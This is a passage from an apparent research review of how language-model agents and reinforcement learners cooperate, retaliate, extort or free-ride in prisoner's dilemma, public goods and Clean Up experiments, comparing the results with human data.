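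Most of the tournaments had 24 players, two of each type. In each of five phases, every pair played a match, and types that scored well got more copies in the next phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros used two models each from Google and OpenAI, and the table gives results for the newer one from each company. "After exploitation" refers to the round after the model cooperated and its partner defected.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash, all moves | Gemini 2.5 Flash, after exploitation | GPT-4o mini, all moves | GPT-4o mini, after exploitation |
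|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 3% | 88% | 16% |
| 25% | 77% | 2% | 87% | 19% |
| 75% | 2% | 0% | 96% | 17% |

Both models usually retaliated, so GPT-4o mini was not an unconditional cooperator. The models differed most when matches were likely to be short. When a match had a 75% chance of ending after each round, the chance of another round was one quarter, well below the one half needed for cooperation. Gemini almost stopped cooperating, while GPT-4o mini cooperated even more than before and had died out by the third phase. It sometimes explained that it wanted to build trust in case the match continued.

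Gemini grew from two copies to sixteen in that tournament. The other eight survivors were a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection. Gemini had played the theoretically recommended strategy, but with nobody left to exploit, these two types could score only about 1 point per round against each other, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

The older pair of models showed a similar difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo cooperated about 80% of the time at both the 10% and 25% settings, while Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 63% to 47%. But cooperativeness didn't always hurt. In the 10% tournament with the newer models, GPT-4o mini grew from two copies to three while Gemini stayed at two. The simple Bayesian player did best, finishing with seven copies.

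Payne and Alloui-Cros then put three developers' models into one tournament, starting with four copies each of Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, the Bayesian player and a random player. Matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round. After being exploited, Claude cooperated 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. GPT-4o mini finished with three copies, Claude with five, and Gemini and the Bayesian player with six each. Claude finished ahead of GPT-4o mini despite being more forgiving, possibly because it was much more likely to return to cooperation after its own successful defections (65% of the time, against 32%), which may have saved it from some retaliation.

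A difference of two copies is weak evidence for that, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. Their rounding rule also hides moderate differences. Apart from small corrections to the total, a type with two copies keeps exactly two unless it earns about 13% less or 12% more than the average type. With the newer models and a 25% chance of ending, no population changed in any phase, and they describe this setting as a sweet spot for stability. The populations may have stayed the same only because matches were short and the scores were too close to change the rounded counts.

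### Language models that write a strategy in advance

Models that choose each move separately sometimes misread the history of play. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) avoided this by asking GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe a complete strategy in words, which GPT-4o then turned into a program. For each of three prompt styles, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, and in half the conditions each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

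The results without noise resemble Axelrod's. Under the basic prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies exploited its cooperative ones, earning 2.09 points per round while the cooperative strategies earned 1.55. Two cooperative strategies playing each other earned 3.00 each. Claude's aggressive strategies earned 1.42 against its cooperative ones, which earned 1.41. They failed to exploit their partners because most of Claude's cooperative strategies resembled tit-for-tat and retaliated.

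Willis and colleagues also had the models criticise and rewrite their own strategies. This made GPT-4o's aggressive strategies more cooperative, which raised their score against cooperative partners from 2.09 to 2.57. The partners' score also rose, to 2.53.

Noise lowers the payoffs of reciprocating strategies. When two tit-for-tat players can make mistakes, one accidental defection sets off alternating retaliation that lasts until another accident. In the long run they spend equal time in all four possible outcomes, for an average payoff of 2.25. Two players that always try to cooperate would average 2.89 at the same error rate. Under the basic prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 2.62 against one another, while Claude's averaged 2.07, less than tit-for-tat would have earned. Claude's average rose to 2.51 when the prompt described a situation such as a trade negotiation instead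 of a game.

To find out which attitude would spread, Willis and colleagues simulated populations of 12 players. The simulation repeatedly copied one player, with higher earners more likely to be copied, and removed another at random until only one attitude was left. If attitudes made no difference to earnings and started in equal numbers, each would take over in a third of runs. Without noise, aggression took over in 4% to 19% of runs, depending on the model and prompt. Noise raised that figure for both models under every prompt, to between 15% and 37%.

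The 37% came from Claude's rewritten strategies, even though aggressive strategies still earned slightly less than cooperative ones, by about 0.03 points, against every type of partner. Cooperators had lost so much of what they earned from each other that the outcome was nearly random.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the test with four newer models and 500 simulated populations per condition. The table shows how often aggression took over, with the range across the three prompts:

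| Model | Equal start, no noise | Equal start, noise | Two-thirds aggressive, no noise | Two-thirds aggressive, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–23% | 24–29% | 12–59% | 60–64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2–24% | 20–40% | 24–65% | 61–77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14–27% | 31–36% | 36–62% | 63–70% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2–12% | 14–31% | 22–46% | 52–66% |
| Expected by chance | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

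Without noise, aggressive strategies did worse than chance in every case, even when they made up two thirds of the starting population. Noise helped them under every model and prompt. GPT-5.4 Mini's rewritten strategies led to a fully cooperative population in 70% of runs without noise, the highest rate in the test, but in only 42% with noise.

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the developer is the strongest predictor of the outcome. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because changing Claude's prompt moved the rate at which aggression took over from 12% to 59% when aggression started with a majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest takeover rates overall, but under the basic prompt with equal starting numbers its rate was only 2%, the same as for Claude and GPT-5.4 Mini. The newer test also had each developer's model code its own strategies, while the original used GPT-4o for all of them,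 so coding differences may explain part of the gap. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost fewer cooperative outcomes to noise than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but the difference is within sampling error.

Both studies used only two-player matches, and each population contained strategies from only one model. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined games with more players and found that selfish strategies came to dominate larger groups when users copied higher earners.

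### Steadfast cooperators among unprompted agents

Jung and colleagues had five small open-weight models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, play 30-round matches against four fixed strategies. Two were extortioners, including the extortion strategy with χ = 3, and two were generous strategies that sustain cooperation. Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, cooperated 53 percentage points more with the generous strategies than with the extortioners. The gap was 33 points for a small DeepSeek reasoning model and 2 points for Olmo-3-7B-Think, also a reasoning model. Of the two ordinary chat models, Gemma 3 cooperated 7 points more with the generous strategies, while Llama 3.1 cooperated 12 points more with the extortioners.

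The reasoning models tended to resist extortion by defecting, so both sides ended up near 1 point per round. Some of that resistance looks accidental. In round 3 of one match, Qwen defected because it calculated the expected payoff of each move for the current round only and found that defection is always better. The same reasoning would lead it to defect against a generous partner. When Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total, Qwen's gap grew to 80 points, and it kept cooperating with generous opponents. The reminder made little difference to Llama.

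Jung and colleagues then formed groups of five agents that all ran on the same model. In each group, zero, two or five agents had instructions to be steadfast cooperators, which meant they should keep cooperating through the final rounds, treat an occasional defection as a mistake, and punish only briefly. The others had no such instructions. Each pair played a ten-round match, and then all pairs played again. The agents did not know whom they had met before.

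In the groups with two, the change in how often the three unprompted agents cooperated, compared with groups that had none, was:

| Model | Change in cooperation by unprompted agents |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +14 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +12 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +1 point |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | −9 points |

Jung and colleagues interpret the gains as a spillover from the steadfast cooperators to the rest of the group. But an unprompted agent in a mixed group plays half its matches against steadfast cooperators, and the gains could come entirely from those matches, with no change in how the unprompted agents treat each other. The losses for Llama and Gemma would fit free-riding on forgiving partners, but the results don't include the points each side earned, so it is unclear who profited.

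For all five models, steadfast cooperators cooperated less in mixed groups than in groups made up entirely of their own kind. The drop was 4 points for Qwen, 19 for DeepSeek and 24 for Gemma. In ten-round matches, Gemma's steadfast agents also first defected more than six rounds earlier in mixed groups. Jung and colleagues' instructions allowed steadfast agents to punish briefly, so part of the drop comes from agents following those instructions. For DeepSeek, the steadfast agents' cooperation fell more in mixed groups than the unprompted agents' cooperation rose.

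## Reinforcement learners that reciprocate or exploit

The strategies in those tournaments stay fixed for a whole match. Reinforcement learners start by behaving randomly and keep adjusting towards whatever earned more. Without intervention, two of them usually learn to defect against each other. The best-known methods for preventing this date from 2017 and 2018 and are no longer current, but later methods build on them.

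### Why independent learners end up defecting

Take a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs an agent 1 point and gives its partner 2. Two cooperators earn 1 point each per round and two defectors earn nothing. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of learners on this game in 50 separate runs. (Their own payoffs are all 2 points lower, which doesn't affect the incentives.) A learner's habits were five numbers: its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each update moved these numbers a small step:

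new habits = old habits + δ × ∇*V*(own habits, partner's habits)

*V* is the learner's expected score, ∇*V* is the change in its strategy that would raise this score fastest if the partner's strategy stayed the same, and δ is the step size. Researchers call an agent that learns this way a naive learner. Pairs of naive learners ended up averaging 0.02 points per round, almost exactly what two constant defectors earn.

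To see why, suppose the partner reacts only to the learner's last move, and let *q* be how much more likely the partner is to cooperate if the learner cooperated than if it defected. By cooperating, the learner gives up 1 point now and gains 2*q* points on average in the next round. Each round counted for 96% as much as the one before, so cooperating is worthwhile only if *q* is above 0.52. Partners with random habits rarely reciprocate that strongly, so both learners drift towards defection. Either could prevent this by reciprocating more, which would give its partner a reason to cooperate. But the update treats the partner as fixed, so it doesn't reinforce moves for their effect on what the partner learns.

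Free-riders make this harder in a group. In the five-agent public goods game with a marginal return of 0.32, an agent loses 0.68 tokens for each token it contributes. It recovers that loss only if the other four together respond with more than 2.1 extra tokens. If all four respond, each needs to add a little over half a token. If only two respond, each would have to add more than one token, so even matching the agent's contribution token for token would not be enough.

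### Clean Up

Unlike in the public goods game, agents in Clean Up have to discover what contributing means. Edward Hughes and colleagues described this five-agent video game in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. The agents move around a grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other, and they earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Waste keeps building up in the river, and the more there is, the more slowly apples grow. At the start there is so much waste that no apples grow.

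An agent must leave the orchard to clear waste with its cleaning beam. It earns nothing for cleaning, and the apples that grow as a result go to whichever agent reaches them first. Agents can also fine each other. A fine takes 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target.

A selfish learner therefore has two problems. It does better in the orchard while somebody else cleans, and it has to learn that the apples it eats now depend on waste cleared earlier. Hughes and colleagues' ordinary learners, which maximised only their own apples, failed to reach good outcomes for the group. It is hard to tell from that failure alone how much came from free-riding and how much from never learning that cleaning helps apples grow.

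### Cooperating while rewards stay high enough

In *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) built a conditional cooperator for games in which an agent can't see what its partner does. The agent decides whether to cooperate based only on its own rewards.

They first trained two ways of playing. Learners that received only their own rewards became selfish, and learners that received the sum of both players' rewards became cooperative. The finished agent switches between the two. It cooperates while its average reward so far is above a threshold *T*, and plays selfishly otherwise:

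*T* = (1 − *s*) × *R*(both cooperate) + *s* × *R*(only this agent cooperates)

*R* is the agent's average reward in each case, and *s*, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved two long-run guarantees for games where average rewards converge regardless of how play began. If the partner always cooperates, both players end up with the full cooperative reward. If the partner keeps the agent's average below *T*, the partner ends up with no more than it would get from mutual defection.

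Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the agent in a fishing game where two players on opposite sides of a lake can't see each other. Young fish appear on one side, worth 1 point, and grow to be worth 3 as they swim to the other, so cooperating means letting the young ones go. With *s* at 0.05, the agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped cooperating with defectors. To allow for bad luck, they based the threshold on the worst tenth of simulated cooperative games instead of the average one.

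Bad luck is a bigger problem when harm comes rarely but in large amounts. In a version of the video game Pong, scoring earned a player 1 point and cost its partner 2, so the cooperative thing to do was to rally forever. In the risky version, scoring cost the partner 20 points but only one time in ten, which is the same on average. The table compares the reward-based agent with an earlier one by the same two researchers, which judges a partner's actions by their expected consequences:

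| Agent and version of Pong | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a defector, compared with defecting too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates, ordinary | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Reward-based, ordinary | 0 | −4.6 | +3.3 |
| Action-based, ordinary | −1.6 | −5.2 | +2.6 |
| Reward-based, risky | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Action-based, risky | −3.6 | −3.1 | +2.5 |

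In the risky version, a partner of the reward-based agent earned more by defecting. The games lasted 1,000 steps, which was too short for the agent to detect a defector reliably from its own average reward. The action-based agent still made cooperation worthwhile for its partner, though it also did worse with copies of itself.

All of these games have two players, so a low reward can only mean bad luck or a defecting partner. With several partners, it is also unclear who is responsible. In the five-agent public goods game, an agent that contributes all 20 tokens gets back 32 if its partners do the same. It gets back 25.6 if one partner gives nothing and the rest give 20, or if all four give 15, so it can't tell from its reward which of these happened.

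Peysakhovich and Lerer did not study this case, but their rule is easy to apply by hand. Suppose four reward-based agents play with one permanent free-rider, and the threshold *T* is 31.68, which is 5% of the way from 32 down to 25.6. All four earn 25.6 in the first round, fall below the threshold and stop contributing. They then earn 20 per round, so their averages never recover. Even if the free-rider began contributing everything, each of the four would earn only 26.4, too little to restart cooperation.

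A reward-based agent can also make up its losses at the expense of agents that always contribute. Suppose it plays with one free-rider and three such contributors. It earns 25.6 in rounds when it contributes and 39.2 when it doesn't, so it free-rides in about 45% of rounds to keep its average near 31.68. This lowers the three contributors' average from 25.6 to about 22.7, while the original free-rider still earns the most.

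A more lenient threshold avoids both outcomes by tolerating the free-rider. At a threshold of 25, for example, the agents keep contributing with one free-rider in the group but stop if there are two. The threshold determines how many free-riders the group tolerates, but it doesn't let the agents target their response at individual free-riders.

### Agents that dislike unequal rewards

Hughes and colleagues gave their agents more information. Each agent could see a running total of every other agent's recent rewards, and it lost points when the totals were unequal. They adapted the formula from Fehr and Schmidt's economic model of fairness:

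*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*e*ⱼ − *e*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ, 0)

Here *r*ᵢ is agent *i*'s actual reward, *u*ᵢ is the reward it learns from, and each sum runs over the other agents. The running total *e* shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step before the newest reward is added. The α term penalises an agent for being behind others, and the β term penalises it for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues loosely compare the two penalties to envy and guilt. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

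Suppose four harvesters in the orchard each have a running total of 10 and a lone cleaner has 0. Guilt then subtracts 0.125 points per step from each harvester's reward, while envy would subtract 50 from the cleaner's.

Guilt led to cooperation in Clean Up, but envy didn't. In groups of five agents with guilt, two agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group collected many apples. An agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its guilt by cleaning, because this lets the others eat more. Envy mainly gives an agent a reason to fine others, and agents don't learn to clean from being fined.

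The results were reversed in Harvest, where cooperating means leaving apples on the trees. Guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent out of five was enough to keep the orchard going, because it fined agents that overharvested. The fines used up much of what the group gained. In both games, the benefits disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, which suggests that the penalties helped partly by giving agents an immediate signal about harm that would otherwise show up much later.

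If only some of the agents have the trait, guilt is much weaker than envy. Hughes and colleagues found that guilt had to be common in the group for cooperation to succeed in Clean Up, and they describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable". A simplified calculation in their appendix helps explain this. Let a defector's short-term payoff be *d*, a cooperator's *c*, and *x*/*N* the fraction of the group that cooperates. With a guilt weight *g*, a defector's payoff becomes

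*d* − *g* × (*d* − *c*) × *x*/*N*

This is less than *c* only when *x*/*N* is greater than 1/*g*. With a weight of 2, for example, an agent with guilt prefers to cooperate only if more than half of the group does. Agents with guilt therefore have a tipping point much like that of Huberman and Glance's bandwagon agents, while selfish agents have none. If too few agents in the group have guilt, they can't reach the tipping point by themselves, and if enough of them do, the selfish agents can free-ride on their cooperation.

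An envious agent can enforce cooperation on its own, but it loses some reward each time it fines another agent. It judges other agents by their rewards, just as Peysakhovich and Lerer's agent judges its partner by the rewards it receives itself, so it can't distinguish an agent that is ahead through luck from one that cheated.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) avoided that problem by comparing contributions instead of rewards. Its agents lost points whenever the amount of waste they cleaned differed from the group average. The penalty for falling one unit below the average was about 15 times the penalty for rising one unit above it. McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents and had 120 people play Clean Up in groups of five. Both agents and people cleaned more, took turns at the river more, and earned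 more as a group when players could identify each other than when they were anonymous. Groups that took turns more also tended to earn more.

These agents are conditional cooperators of a sort, because the average they try to match rises and falls with what the others do. But they all had the same kind of motive. In a group with a selfish free-rider, the lopsided penalty would give the others little reason to cut back, so the free-rider could probably exploit them for a long time.

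### Learners that influence what their partner learns

An agent motivated by guilt or reputation cooperates because its designers changed what it wants. Foerster and colleagues left their agents selfish and changed how they learn. Their method, called LOLA after the initials of the paper's title, has an agent maximise its score after its partner's next learning step, not its score against the partner as it is now:

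*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇*V*₂(θ₁, θ₂)

θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' habits, *V*₁ and *V*₂ are their expected scores, and η is the size of the partner's learning step. ∇*V*₂ is the direction in which the partner expects to improve. Compared with naive learning, this adds one term to the agent's update, which multiplies two effects: how much the agent gains when its partner's habits change, and how much its own habits alter the direction in which its partner learns.

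The extra term rewards reciprocity. If an agent's reciprocity is *q*, its partner gains 1.92*q* − 1 points from each act of cooperation. Increasing *q* therefore pushes the partner's learning towards cooperation, and the agent gains 2 points each time the partner cooperates. A naive learner would ignore this benefit.

Pairs of LOLA agents mostly played something like tit-for-tat and averaged 0.94 points per round, close to the 1 point for full cooperation. The retrospective *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the result surprised the researchers.

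The same term can also lead to extortion. A naive partner learns to cooperate as soon as *q* is above 0.52, so a LOLA agent does not need to reciprocate fully. If the agent cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects, the partner still does best by always cooperating. The partner then earns 0.2 points per round and the agent earns 1.4, whereas each would earn 1 with tit-for-tat.

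In Foerster and colleagues' experiments the advantage was smaller:

| Pairing | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LOLA and naive | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| LOLA and LOLA | 0.96 | 0.96 |

These scores imply that in the mixed pair, the naive learner cooperated about 63% of the time and the LOLA agent about 55%. The naive learner earned less than the LOLA agent, but far more than it did with another naive learner. With either kind of partner, an agent earned more by using LOLA than by learning naively. Foerster and colleagues also tried an agent that assumed its partner was using LOLA. It earned only 0.83 against a LOLA agent, so anticipating one more step gave it no advantage.

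LOLA needs access to its partner's exact policy, which an agent in a real mixed group usually wouldn't have. Foerster and colleagues tested a version that estimates the policy from the partner's behaviour. They used a game where two agents collect red and blue coins, and taking a coin of the partner's colour hurts the partner. LOLA agents with access to the exact policy picked up their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for those that had to estimate it. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

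LOLA also assumes that its partner is a naive learner, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape its partner without adapting to being shaped itself. COLA attempts to remove this inconsistency. *LOQA* (2024) lists other revisions, including one that blends LOLA with a more stable method.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) dropped the assumption about how partners learn. Its agent, M-FOS, treats a whole repeated game as a single move. After each game, the partner learns from what happened and M-FOS chooses its strategy for the next one. M-FOS maximises its total score over 100 such games, so it can plan much further ahead than one learning step. Against naive learners it discovered the extortion strategy that Press and Dyson had described, and it learned to exploit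 LOLA agents too. Two M-FOS agents learned to cooperate with each other when Lu and colleagues first trained them against naive learners and then gradually replaced those with other M-FOS agents.

These tests of extortion and cooperation involved pairs of agents. LOLA's formula works for any number of agents, but the reciprocity it produces relies on rewarding one partner and not another, which agents can't do in a public goods game.

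### Training against varied partners

Lu and colleagues' training schedule suggests that learning to exploit can be a step towards learning to cooperate, an idea that later research developed. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explained this using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agent that meets naive learners learns to extort them, and so stops constantly defecting. When two such agents meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and both end up cooperating. A population therefore needs both naive learners and agents that learn to extort them.

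Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that the same agent can both reciprocate and exploit. Their agents are small neural networks that remember the game so far, which lets them adapt to a partner during a game without any change to the network. This is called in-context learning, and language models can do it too. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the network between games.

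Each agent played half of its 100-round games against another learner and half against a simple program with five random probabilities of cooperating. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had. They ended up cooperating with one another, with either of two training methods. Two changes made them defect instead:

- When Weis and colleagues removed the simple programs, the agents no longer had a reason to learn how to adapt to different partners.
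- When Weis and colleagues told each agent at the start what kind of partner it had, it no longer needed to work this out during the game.

Weis and colleagues also tested the steps separately. They trained an agent only against the simple programs, and it learned to find the best response to each during a game. They then froze its network and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort the first. The extortioner earned about 1.25 points per round with one training method, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation, and about 0.9 with the other. When they trained two extortioners against each other, each drew the other towards cooperation within a game, and training then made this shift permanent.

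The last step was not always reliable. With A2C, a standard method and one of the two used for training, pairs of extortioners first moved towards cooperation, but some later collapsed into mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

These agents cooperated with one another, but when they worked out that their partner was a program that didn't reciprocate much, they mostly defected. Defecting makes sense against a program that always defects, but it is also the best response to one that always cooperates. In a group that included unconditional cooperators, the learners would probably reciprocate with one another and free-ride on the rest. Weis and colleagues studied only two-player games, so it remains open whether an agent could tell several partners apart at once.

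Researchers have also begun applying opponent shaping to language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) divides earlier methods into those like LOLA, which build the partner's learning rule into their own, and those like M-FOS, which learn from experience how their actions change a partner. Weis and colleagues place that paper's own method in the second group and a 2025 paper by Piche and colleagues, on training language models in social dilemmas, in the first. The results of Weis and colleagues suggest that such training may need less special machinery than either type of method uses, since language models already adapt in context. But their networks were tiny and learned only this game, so this is still a hypothesis about language models.

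### Punishment that adapts to its target

A fine, unlike a withheld contribution, hurts only the agent it is aimed at, but agents still have to decide whom to fine and when to stop. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method in which each agent trains a second network to detect defection. The network learns which of each partner's actions would most reduce the agent's own reward. An action counts as defection if the network gives it a higher probability than it would get by chance, and more harmful actions bring larger fines. In a public goods game with partial contributions, the fines on the method's scale were 1 for giving nothing, 0.79 and 0.70 for two small contributions, and 0 for a full contribution.

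The agent also tracks whether its fines work. It divides the game into periods and checks whether the partner defected less than before. Its chance of punishing that partner is

1 − (share of past periods in which punishment failed)

In Tang and colleagues' public goods game, five agents each have 1 token and a marginal return of 0.6, so an agent loses 0.4 by contributing. If the four others each fine a defector *F*, an agent does better by contributing when 4*F* is more than 0.4, so *F* must be above 0.1. In their simulations, a fine of 0.3 was enough for full cooperation at every cost to the punisher they tried. With a fine of 0.2, cooperation failed when punishing was expensive.

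That calculation assumes that all four partners punish. If only one uses the method, the fine must exceed 0.4 by the same reasoning. Tang and colleagues' main setting of 0.7 would still be large enough, but one agent would bear the entire cost of enforcement.

They also tested the method in four video games, though not in Clean Up. In the coin game, removing the trained detector reduced the group's reward from 24.6 to almost zero. Removing the adaptive probability kept the reward at 24.6, because agents that all used the method soon stopped defecting and there was little to punish.

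Adaptation mattered only against partners whose behavior didn't change. Against a program that always defected, the adaptive agent punished often at first and then less and less, while the version without adaptation kept paying for fines that had no effect. Punishing less saves the punisher money, but it also lets a free-rider escape punishment if it keeps defecting for long enough.

Agents in this method also don't choose whether to punish, because the formula determines it. Punishing is a contribution to a public good, since the punisher gives up some of its own reward and everyone benefits if the target starts to cooperate. A partner without the formula could contribute its token, never fine anybody and earn more than the agents that punish.

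## Do language models match the cooperation around them? A network experiment compared with human data

Reinforcement learners learn their behavior in the game they train on, whereas a language model's behavior comes from its general training. Researchers have to infer from the language model's moves whether it is a conditional cooperator.

### Response curves

In a network experiment, each player interacts only with its neighbours. To measure conditional cooperation, researchers calculate how often a player cooperates for each number of neighbours who cooperated in the previous round. They do this separately for rounds after the player itself cooperated and rounds after it defected, so a player with four neighbours has two curves of five points each. A free-rider's curves are flat at 0%, an unconditional cooperator's are flat at 100%, and a conditional cooperator's rise with the number of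 cooperating neighbours.

People tend to cooperate more after they have just cooperated, a pattern researchers call moody conditional cooperation. According to *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, earlier experiments found that people who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again when more of the people around them had cooperated. Among people who had just defected, that likelihood stayed flat or fell. In the paper's own experiment, with groups of four, it rose in both cases.

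Researchers usually pool all players into one pair of curves, which can create patterns that no player follows. Suppose half the players cooperate in 80% of rounds and half in 20%, whatever anyone else does. A player that has just cooperated is probably one of the frequent cooperators, so the pooled rate is 68% after cooperation and 32% after defection. This looks like moody cooperation, although no player's choice depends on its previous one. If everyone cooperates less over time, the pooled curve can also rise with the number of cooperating neighbours, because the rounds with many cooperating neighbours are mostly early ones, when all players cooperated more. The tables that the Zurich students filled in avoid both problems, because each student answered for every level of contribution.

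### The same network with people and with Llama 4

The human data come from Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. They put 625 people on a lattice where everyone had four neighbours, and 604 others on an uneven network where people had between 2 and 16. Each player made one choice per round that applied to all their neighbours, so they couldn't reward one neighbour and punish another.

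A player earned 7 points for each cooperating neighbour if it cooperated and 10 if it defected. It earned nothing from a defecting neighbour either way. With four cooperating neighbours, a player earned 28 points by cooperating and 40 by defecting. The game thus has an incentive of "greed", because defecting against cooperators earns more, but not of "fear", because cooperating with defectors earns no less than defecting.

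*Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) describes how cooperation fell from about 60% to about 35% on both networks. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that people were more likely to cooperate if they and many of their neighbours had just done so, and concluded that people ignored their neighbours' earnings.

Two members of that team helped repeat the experiment with language models. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used the same networks and payoffs and tried nine open-weight models on the lattice. Cooperation rates differed widely, and Qwen3 32B cooperated most. Meta's Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. Its average on the lattice is therefore close to the human one partly because they picked the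 closest of nine models.

The table compares people with groups made up entirely of Llama 4 agents. In the reshuffled conditions, players got new neighbours every round. "Spread" is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, in percentage points.

| Network and players | Average cooperation | Spread | After cooperating | After defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, people | 37% | 17 | 51% | 28% |
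| Lattice, Llama 4 | 29% | 7 | 28% | 30% |
| Uneven, people | 41% | 16 | 53% | 32% |
| Uneven, Llama 4 | 31% | 15 | 37% | 29% |
| Reshuffled lattice, people | 29% | 21 | 53% | 19% |
| Reshuffled lattice, Llama 4 | 24% | 5 | 18% | 26% |
| Reshuffled uneven, people | 32% | 21 | 52% | 23% |
| Reshuffled uneven, Llama 4 | 36% | 9 | 42% | 33% |

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues did not report the last two columns, but they can be estimated from the averages and from how often players repeated their last move. On the lattice, people changed their move in 36% of rounds. Over a long game, a player stops cooperating about as often as they start again, so people stopped in about 18% of rounds. They cooperated in 37% of rounds, so they stopped after about half of the rounds in which they cooperated.

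People cooperated 51% of the time after cooperating and 28% of the time after defecting. On the lattice, Llama 4 was almost equally likely to cooperate after either move. Part of the human gap may come from pooling data across people, since some consistently cooperate more than others. Given the 17-point spread in people's cooperation rates, these differences could explain at most about 12 of the 23 points.

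Llama 4 did react to its neighbours, often more strongly than people did. But on the lattice, its curve differed from the human one by an average of 39 percentage points after cooperation and 22 after defection, and after defection it also sloped in the opposite direction. Every condition used the same payoffs, so we can't tell from this experiment whether Llama 4 would have reacted to different ones.

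The narrow spread is easier to explain. All 625 agents on the lattice ran on the same model with the same instructions, and they differed only in what they had just seen. Each prompt described only the previous round, while people could remember further back. Randomly varying the models' temperature (which controls how random their answers are) didn't widen the spread much, and describing agents as students or giving them a gender made little difference to the results. On the uneven network, agents had different numbers of neighbours and so received different prompts, which may be one reason their spread was closer to the human one.

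### Why coin-flippers made the groups look more human

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also mixed in agents that chose at random, because some people in the original experiment seemed to play that way. They used 20% random agents as their main example and tested other shares on the lattice. The table shows the typical difference from the human results, in percentage points.

| Share of random agents | Group's cooperation, by round | Individual cooperation rates | Curve after cooperation | Curve after defection |
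|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8 | 10.1 | 39.7 | 23.7 |
| 20% | 10.9 | 8.1 | 25.5 | 18.0 |
| 50% | 5.7 | 3.7 | 9.6 | 14.0 |
| 60% | 4.9 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 13.7 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 11.9 | 3.5 | 18.1 |

When 20% of the agents chose at random, changes in cooperation matched the human data more closely, but the overall level of cooperation did not. Most measures matched the human data best when at least half the agents chose at random.

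The coin-flippers improved the match with the human data even though they didn't react to anyone. They cooperated half the time, which raised the average from 29% towards the human 37%, and mixing two kinds of agent widened the spread. They almost perfectly fit the curve for people who had just cooperated, because those people cooperated again about half the time. They fit poorly with the curve for people who had just defected, who cooperated only 28% of the time.

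So a group can have a human-like cooperation rate, and even a human-like response curve as a whole, although most of its members aren't conditional cooperators. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) also describes human groups as mixtures of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators. To identify each member's type, researchers need to vary its partners' behavior and plot a separate response curve for each member.

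Suri and Watts (2011) faced this problem with people in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*. In groups of 24, the shape of the network had no significant effect on average contributions. This could mean people weren't conditional cooperators, or that they were but cooperation didn't build up between neighbours. To test both explanations, Suri and Watts added artificial players that always contributed everything or nothing. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) similarly uses scripted partners to test language models.

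### Matching on request but not over ten rounds

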